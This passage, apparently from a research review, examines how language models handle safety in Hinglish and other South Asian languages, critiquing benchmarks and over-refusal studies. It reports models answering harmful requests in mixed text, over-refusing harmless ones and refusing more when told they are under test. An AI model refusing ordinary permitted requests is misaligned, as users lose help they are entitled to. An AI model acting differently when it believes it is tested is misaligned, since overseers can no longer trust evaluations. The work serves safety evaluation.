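The question, replies and numbers in this example are invented. A Hindi speaker with limited English types "Yeh tablet doodh ke saath le sakte hain kya?" ("Can I take this tablet with milk?"). If asked ten times, the model would answer yes six times and no four times, so it should express doubt.

The first choice is the language of the reply. Hindi in Latin letters would suit this user, because Hindi supplies the grammar of the message and is the user's stronger language. If the model replies "It might be okay" in English, the user may understand "okay" but miss "might".

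If it does reply in Hindi, the doubt still has to survive:

| What happens to the doubt | Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Shayad le sakte hain, par pakka nahi hai. | Perhaps you can, but it isn't certain. |
| Weakened | Aam taur par le sakte hain. | Usually you can. |
| Lost | Haan, le sakte hain. | Yes, you can. |

The second reply sounds careful, but it describes what is usual and does not admit that the model may be wrong. Even the first reply can fail to convey doubt if the user takes *shayad* as politeness, as Japanese readers may do with Japanese hedges. In all these cases the model has the same knowledge and internal confidence, and a test of token probabilities alone would show no difference.

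### Counting hedges in mixed replies

An English word list would miss *shayad* ("perhaps"), and it could also misclassify doubt as confidence. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which uses such a list on English text, counts "clearly" as a sign of confidence unless an English negative comes just before it. In "mujhe clearly nahi pata" ("I don't clearly know"), the negative *nahi* is Hindi and comes after "clearly", so the same rule would count an admission of ignorance as confidence.

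Adding Hindi words to the list would help, but bilingual raters would still have to judge how strong each phrase sounds. They would also need replies to the same questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish, from prompts that don't ask for hedges. To separate the effect of mixing languages in the question from the effect of the reply language, researchers could ask the model each Hinglish question twice, telling it to answer once in English and once in Hindi. OLA's results suggest that most models would comply.

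## Refusals and the recognition of harm in mixed text

A model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, detect the harm and answer anyway, or refuse a harmless request. Tests that include mixed text mostly measure whether models detect harm. Evidence about refusals comes mainly from requests written in a single language.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model's internal states can register harm that its answers ignore. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gave models harmful and harmless requests in many languages and computed a score for each one:

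Harm score = h · v

Here h is the model's hidden state for the request, and v is a direction taken from languages with plenty of training text. Removing v made models refuse less in those languages. In languages with little training text, the models often answered harmful requests, but the score still separated them from harmless ones. In Gemma, harmful requests scored lower on average in these languages. If a model refuses only above a certain score, a general downward shift could explain why it answers these requests.

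Safety filters can have the same problem. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter whose risk score perfectly separated harmful messages about gambling from harmless ones, but the filter's recommended action still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

The opposite mistake is to treat every harmless answer as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A model that reads Hinglish poorly could likewise look safe because it fails to answer, and could become less safe as its Hinglish improves.

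Banerjee et al. (2025) found that open models answered far more harmful requests in mixed text than in English. Counting harmful answers can't show whether a model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and answered anyway, so researchers also need to test recognition.

### Accuracy as mixing increases

In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), Das, Parmar and colleagues tested 19 models on English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all in Latin letters. The seven tasks were word analogies, breaking questions into steps, maths, paraphrase, sentiment, logical inference and toxicity detection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the mixed text by replacing English words at three levels, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. Each task had 100 items per language and level, for a total of 8,400 mixed items. The only single-language baseline is English.

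These are average accuracies over all seven tasks, in per cent, for seven of the models:

| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Sarvam-30B (built for Indian languages) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
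| Mistral 3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 |

Das and colleagues describe a severe decline that grows with the amount of mixing. Mistral 3B's results fit that description, but Llama 3.1 8B lost only about two points. Two Qwen3 models and TamilLLaMA scored higher on mixed text than on English. The larger Qwen3 model scored lower in English than the smaller one, so its low English baseline may reflect badly formatted answers.

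Most of the loss occurs by the 25% level. Three models have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error. Without them, the average falls from 45.8% in English to 42.2%, 41.1% and 40.6% at the three levels.

The loss per replaced word was roughly the same from English to the lowest level of mixing as from the lowest level to the highest. The levels differ less than their labels imply, as the measured share of replaced words averaged 25%, 29% and 36%. Going from English to the lowest level replaced about 25% of the words and lowered scores by 3.6 points. Going from there to the highest level replaced another 11% and lowered scores by a further 1.6 points. This comparison is only rough because the share also varied greatly by task. At the highest level, it was 15% in maths and 98% in toxicity detection.

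### Toxicity scores below 50%

Most models scored below 50% on toxicity detection. Das and colleagues call this a critical safety gap and attribute it to safety training in English. The result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Das and colleagues say they balanced the task's two labels, toxic and non-toxic, so a model that couldn't recognise toxicity should get about half the answers right by guessing. A score well below half suggests that something other than poor recognition is lowering the results.

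The scoring may be responsible. An answer counted as correct only if its label exactly matched the reference, and the prompt told models to reply in the language and script of the input. The paper's appendix also lists the label among the parts the researchers mixed. A model could recognise an insult, write the right label in the wrong language and get no credit. A model that refused to discuss the insult could also get no credit.

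It is also unclear whether the toxic text was mixed. According to the appendix, the researchers left it unmixed and changed only the label and the explanation, but the printed example is a Hindi insult in Latin letters that contains the English word "loser". Das and colleagues don't state the English score for this task, so the models may have done just as badly without mixing.

Further training greatly improved the format and accuracy of answers on the other tasks. After training on mixed examples, Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference answer 86.4% of the time. The published breakdown covers five tasks but not toxicity. In OLA, preference training on which language to reply in carried over to a language not used in that training, but it is unclear whether training to recognise harm would also carry over.

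Two tests of safety filters gave less alarming results. SITO's commercial filter caught harm in code-switched text and in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, at least as often as in English. Each mixed group had only 83 to 95 cases, so a difference of several points could be due to chance. *Going PLACES* (2026) used prompts that people had written for image generators. For 2.13% of these prompts, one filter flagged the English translation but passed the mixed original.

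Filters may also remain fairly confident when they miss harmful text. In Du and colleagues' tests, which covered whole languages rather than mixed text, confidence on safety tasks fell much less than accuracy.

### Consistency across twelve languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests whether language models answer the same request equally safely in different South Asian languages. Each prompt is in a single language and that language's own script, so the benchmark does not cover mixed text. It has 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, or 6,000 in all, which researchers wrote in English and native speakers translated. The topics include caste, religion, politics and health, and 125 of the 500 prompts are harmless controls.

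Ten models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. This table shows five of the models. The last column is the paper's measure of how consistently a model's answers got the same label across languages.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
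| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% | 63.8% |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that over 45% of harmful prompts received inconsistent labels across languages, and that all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of agreement, because 12.8% is too low if more than half of the harmful prompts had identical labels.

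Exact agreement among 12 answers is a demanding standard. If each answer independently has an 84% chance of getting the model's usual label, the probability that all 12 match is 0.84¹², or about 12%. A figure of 12.8% is therefore compatible with a model that gives its usual label in about ten of the 12 languages.

Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with language. The models' settings allowed some randomness, so an answer could change even if someone asked the same question twice in Hindi. GPT-4o's labels also matched people's only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64 on a sample of 3,000 answers). Repeating each prompt in one language would be a useful control, because it would show how often the label changed when the language didn't.

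The labels overlap because a safe answer can include "a clear and appropriate refusal" under the guidelines for human annotators, but refusals also have their own label. If a model politely declines in Hindi and gives a harmless explanation in Odia, the labels may differ although neither answer is dangerous. A change from unsafe to safe is more worrying. Answers to a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes were labelled unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

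For the weakest models, the benchmark seems to measure language ability as much as safety. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, but under 5% of Qwen1.5's answers were labelled safe. At least four in five of its answers to harmless prompts must therefore have received another label. The unsafe category includes misleading statements, so an ordinary factual error or a garbled answer could be labelled unsafe.

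Grok-3 was still far more consistent than Mistral 7B under the same judge, so the models clearly differ in consistency. But IndicSafe can't show whether adding English words to Hindi makes the labels more or less stable.

### Refusing harmless requests

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found over-refusal too. Models refused 4–9% of the harmless controls, and Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, provide the English baseline that this comparison needs. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Sarvam-M. With an ordinary prompt, their average refusal rates were:

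| Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Hindi | 78.9% | 4.3% |
| Bengali | 76.3% | 5.9% |
| Kannada | 75.1% | 9.7% |
| Telugu | 74.9% | 9.0% |
| Tamil | 70.0% | 5.6% |

In Hindi, the models refused about as many harmful requests as in English but more than twice as many harmless ones. In Tamil, they refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. General caution can't explain the Tamil result, because a more cautious model would also refuse more harmful requests. General caution is consistent with Gemma's results in Kannada, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 71.9% to 93.0% and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 14.5%.

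In some of these refusals, the model probably failed to understand the request or to write a proper answer, since the judge counted any answer without substantive help as a refusal. Qwen 2.5 also reached the length limit in 12–22% of its answers to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The Telugu figures are the least reliable. A native speaker disagreed with 68 of the judge's 320 labels, and in every case thought the model had complied where the judge had recorded a refusal.

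The refusal rate for Hinglish may fall between those for English and Hindi, as its accuracy often does. If so, these models would refuse roughly 2–4% of harmless Hinglish requests. This is a guess, and mixing languages could add other problems. In the invented question "Machhar kill karne ka best tareeka kya hai?" ("What's the best way to kill mosquitoes?"), the alarming word, "kill", is in English and the harmless one, *machhar* ("mosquito"), is in Hindi. A model that understands only the English words might refuse, much as the words "test tube" misled models in the Mumbai health questions.

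Few studies have measured refusals on mixed text directly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) put part of each prompt into Spanish or Chinese and left the rest in English. This had no measurable effect on refusals of harmless items in four models. But the test used only about 50 such items, and the estimates ranged from 8 points fewer refusals to 6 points more, so it could have missed a modest effect. The prompts also seem to have switched languages between parts rather than within a sentence.

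*BanglaShield* (2026) is closer to what users write, with Bangla prompts in native script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. Its harmless controls come from product reviews, few of which are likely to resemble a harmful request, so they may be too easy to reveal much over-refusal. The question about mosquitoes would be a harder test of over-refusal.

Garg and colleagues also found that telling models they were taking a safety test made them refuse more often. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. Hinglish prompts that look like a test could therefore make a model seem both safer and more over-cautious than it is with ordinary users. Comparing the results with an English baseline wouldn't fully correct for this, because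 English answers changed less.

### Low stereotype scores in Hinglish

A model can also cause harm through bias, by reproducing a stereotype when no one has asked for anything dangerous. In *Safety Alignment Illusion*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured bias in English, Hinglish, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Tamil. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English, and bilingual annotators corrected the translations. Some of the Hinglish examples are almost entirely romanised Hindi.

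Six open models, including TinyLlama, GPT-2 and Gemma, read sentences with a gap. For a sentence about a Sikh man, the stereotyped word was "quarrelsome" and the opposite was "compromising". The researcher compared how surprising the model found each word, using its loss, which is lower for more probable text:

Bias score = loss for the opposite word − loss for the stereotyped word

If the losses are 4.0 and 2.5, the score is 1.5, so the model finds the stereotype more natural. Bhatnagar changed negative scores to zero and then averaged:

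| Language | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.46 |
| Hindi | 1.41 |
| English | 1.40 |
| Marathi | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 1.38 |
| Hinglish | 1.30 |

Hinglish has the lowest score, below both English and Hindi. Yet Bhatnagar reports that paired statistical tests found significantly less bias in English than in every other language, including Hinglish. Bhatnagar doesn't reconcile the two results.

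The treatment of negative scores could explain the conflict. Here are two invented languages with two prompts each:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Language B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Language A shows no overall preference for stereotypes but gets the higher score once the negative value becomes zero. The paper's description suggests that the paired tests used the original scores. If so, English could be less biased by that measure and still have a higher average in the table. The low average for Hinglish may then mean only that its scores varied less.

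Bhatnagar suggests that Hinglish scored low because models have seen little of it in training. This is plausible, since a model that doesn't understand a sentence is less likely to favor one word over the other, and its score should therefore be closer to zero. A low score would then reflect weak comprehension rather than fairness, and bias could increase as models got better at Hinglish.

The other languages fit this explanation less well. GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, and it probably understands Bengali in its own script even less than Hinglish in Latin letters. If weak comprehension lowered the scores, Bengali should also have scored low, but it had the highest score. The test offers a way to check comprehension, because each prompt had a meaningless third option, such as "sleep" for the Sikh man's nature. A model that understood the sentence should prefer either of the other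 two. Comparing how often models preferred the meaningless option in each language would show where they were confused, but Bhatnagar doesn't report this.

The results are also weak evidence about the effects of safety training. Bhatnagar attributes the lower bias in English to safety training centred on English, but that result pools all six open models, and at least one of them, GPT-2 from 2019, never had any safety training. Bhatnagar also concludes that Hinglish shares the full bias profile of the Indian languages. The tests found no significant differences between them, but that is weaker evidence than a test showing that they are alike.

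### What developers report

Little is publicly known about how developers test mixed text. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. Of the 24 models with a system report, 20 supported many languages. Only five reports described both multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The count is more than a year old and doesn't separate mixed text from text in a single language.

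Academic research had a similar gap. Among the 2024 safety papers that Yong and colleagues classified, 118 covered only English and 35 covered other languages. About half of the English-only papers from 2020 to 2024 did not state which language they studied.

An average score over many languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, an early open model that averaged 69.3 for harmlessness over ten languages but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. If a developer added Hinglish to a list of 20 languages, a drop of 40 points in Hinglish would lower the average by only about two.

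By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had recognised mixed-language prompts as a distinct way in which safeguards can fail (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). The document covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It recommends reporting results by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script, but gives no refusal rates.

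The brief also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product. A chatbot may refuse because the model recognised the harm or because a separate filter blocked the request, and the model and filter may handle Hinglish differently. Automated judges also need checking in every language. In an international test that the brief describes, the judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. Garg and colleagues' judge also recorded refusals in Telugu that a native speaker didn't see.

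Government testing has begun to cover Indian languages but not yet mixtures of them. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), published in July by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, tests refusals in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. All five models in the pilot refused every harmful request, but each was given only five. A model that answered a third of harmful requests would still refuse five in a row about 13% of the time.

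The same suite tests over-refusal with ordinary questions about public services, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar, India's identity system. It scores these together with harmful requests, so a low score could mean that a model helps with fraud or that it refuses to explain enrolment. Reporting the two failure rates separately, and adding Hinglish versions of both kinds of request, would show which failure Hinglish users face.
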